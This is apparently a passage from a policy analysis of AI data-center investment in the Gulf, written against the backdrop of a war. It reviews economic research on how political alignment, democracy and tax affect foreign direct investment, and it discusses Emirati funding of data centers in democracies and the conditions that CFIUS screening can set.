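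In Saudi Arabia, Humain said its plan for more than 6 GW remained on schedule. Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) reports that the company planned to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors. At $41 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for about 60 MW, or 1% of the plan.

Investors have also added projects. Yamna, a British company, was reported in October to be planning a $1.3 billion AI data center in Salalah, on Oman's southern coast, well away from the Strait of Hormuz. Amazon said it was working to replace its damaged infrastructure. Yet MEED's *Gulf data centre ambitions face delivery test* (2026) describes the region's planned data centers as "almost entirely at the design stage", when canceling a project costs investors much less than it would midway through construction.

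Cancelled projects are hard to find in public reports, but companies have little reason to announce that they have abandoned an early plan. The decision to finish Stargate UAE is also weak evidence of how investors see new projects, because a company that has already paid for most of a building compares only the remaining cost with the full value of the finished site. G42 and Humain have state backing and a political mission to make their countries' economies less dependent on oil, so they may continue where a private company would stop.

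Other changes in 2026 make the war's effect harder to isolate. The UAE's promotion to the most favored export group in July made building there more attractive, and the shortage of computing power made almost any site with electricity valuable. Foreign investors' decisions on whether to fund Humain, and American companies' decisions on whether to commit to the later phases in Abu Dhabi, will be better evidence of the war's effect than the completion of buildings planned before it.

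The war may do more lasting damage by driving away workers, since foreign engineers can leave. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15% of the UAE's AI specialists were educated there, compared with nearly 70% in the United States. Gulf governments have also become less confident in American protection, according to Nakhoul, though some people had expected the AI deals to strengthen it.

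### Whether investment follows alliances or democracy

The war is a single case, but economists have studied foreign direct investment (FDI) across many countries and decades. FDI occurs when a company builds or buys a business abroad. In *Investing in Friends*, Aiyar, Malacrino and Presbitero (2024) examined new foreign projects from 2003 onward using a gravity model, which predicts investment between two countries from characteristics such as their size and the distance between them. They added a measure of how similarly the two governments vote at the United Nations. Countries that voted more alike invested more in each other, and the relationship became stronger after 2018, as trade tensions grew between the United States and China.

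Political distance has a moderate effect on investment. The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* (April 2023) estimated that investment between two countries is about 17% lower if their political distance is at the third quartile instead of the first. Canada and Jordan differ by roughly that much in their political distance from the United States.

Political alignment with the United States probably matters more for AI data centers than for most investments, because the United States controls exports of the chips they use. But a country's votes at the United Nations are a poor predictor of whether it gets those chips. The UAE often votes differently from the United States, yet American companies are helping to build one of the world's largest AI campuses there.

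The evidence on whether democracy itself attracts foreign direct investment (FDI) is mixed. Jensen (2003), in *Democratic Governance and Multinational Corporations*, compared more than 100 countries and found that democracies attracted as much as 70% more FDI than autocracies. Li and Resnick (2003), in *Reversal of Fortunes*, studied 53 developing countries from 1982 to 1995. They found that democracy increased FDI by improving the protection of property rights, but that among countries with equally strong property rights, the more democratic ones received less. They suggested that democratic governments find it harder to offer foreign companies generous incentives or protect them from competition.

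These findings conflict less than they seem to. If secure property is one of the main benefits democracy offers investors, a study that holds it constant leaves out much of democracy's advantage. The studies also cover different countries, and neither can rule out that something else, such as a country's history, affects both its politics and its investment.

Later work supports the property-rights explanation. Jensen (2008) found in *Political Risk, Democratic Institutions, and Foreign Direct Investment* that insurers charged less to cover political risk where institutions constrained the executive. Asiedu and Lien (2011) found in *Democracy, Foreign Direct Investment and Natural Resources* that, across 112 developing countries, democracy encouraged FDI only where natural resources made up a small enough share of exports. The Gulf's oil exporters may therefore be a poor test of whether autocracy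 deters investors in general.

The finding about property rights probably applies to data centers, since their buildings and power supply can't be moved. Li and Resnick's explanation for democracy's disadvantage also seems relevant, because voters can block a data center more easily in Virginia than in Abu Dhabi. But the percentages don't apply to data centers, because they come mostly from ordinary businesses before the AI boom and exclude companies' investment in their own countries. Most American data centers belong to American companies, so they don't count as FDI.

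Estimates of how FDI responds to tax have a similar limitation. *FDI and Taxation* (Feld and Heckemeyer, 2011) combined 704 estimates from 45 studies. The median implies that cutting a country's tax rate by one percentage point increases FDI by about 2.5%. An earlier review of 25 studies, *Taxation and Foreign Direct Investment* (de Mooij and Ederveen, 2003), found an average increase of 3.3%.

The median would imply roughly 60% more investment from a tax holiday that removed a 25% tax. That would be an unreliable forecast for India's data centers, because most of the studies examined much smaller tax differences. FDI also includes takeovers and money that companies move between subsidiaries to save tax, neither of which adds computing power.

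### Gulf money in democratic countries

Gulf investors are also putting money into data centers in democracies. The most prominent is the Emirati fund MGX, whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, also controls G42. MGX plans to build a 1.4 GW campus near Paris with Mistral, Nvidia and the French public investment bank Bpifrance. Just Security reports that MGX recently increased its commitment.

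MGX has also invested in the United States. It was one of the first four equity investors in OpenAI's American Stargate project. In October 2025 it joined a group including BlackRock, Microsoft and Nvidia that agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers for about $40 billion. Funding a new campus can add capacity, but buying existing data centers doesn't do so by itself.

The war makes data centers abroad more attractive to Gulf funds, because a site near Paris is much safer from Iranian missiles than one in the Gulf. If the funds build abroad with money they would otherwise have spent at home, the war will have moved compute toward democracies without any policy. If they only replace other investors in France or Texas, the total compute in democracies won't change.

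Whether Emirati ownership weakens a democracy's control depends on what the Emirati fund owns. A minority shareholder in the building receives part of the profits but can't decide which models run there. The owner of the chips has more power because it can choose its customers. An investor with a seat on the board may learn about the customers' plans. A fund can also gain influence by paying in stages. If France needs Emirati money for the next phase of a campus, it may hesitate to criticize the UAE.

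The host country also gains leverage. Western governments froze Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, and France could freeze MGX's stake in a crisis. But the fund could still spend profits from its other investments on data centers in Abu Dhabi. On balance, a French campus with MGX as a minority investor, provided that French or other trusted companies run it, seems better for democracies than the same campus in the UAE.

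### What investment screening can demand

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), an interagency panel, screens foreign investments and can negotiate conditions, and the president can block a deal. CFIUS can review takeovers of American businesses, as well as some minority investments in companies that handle critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. In the European Union, national governments make the final decision on foreign investments.

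For a data center, the conditions could keep the investor off the board, bar its staff from the server halls and withhold technical information. The government could also require that citizens manage security and that outside auditors check compliance. These measures protect the site's operation and data while letting the investor earn a return, which it could still spend on AI at home.

CFIUS generally can't review a new business that a foreign investor builds from scratch, unless the land is near a sensitive government site. It can review the purchase of an existing data center company much more easily. A government that wants conditions on a new campus may have to attach them to the permit, the grid connection or a public loan rather than rely on screening.

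A review also takes time, but starting it while the developer waits for power would avoid most of the cost of the delay. President Trump's America First Investment Policy (2025) promised a faster process for investors from allied and partner countries, with access depending on how independent they are of China. Like the export rules, it did not require the investor's home country to be a democracy.
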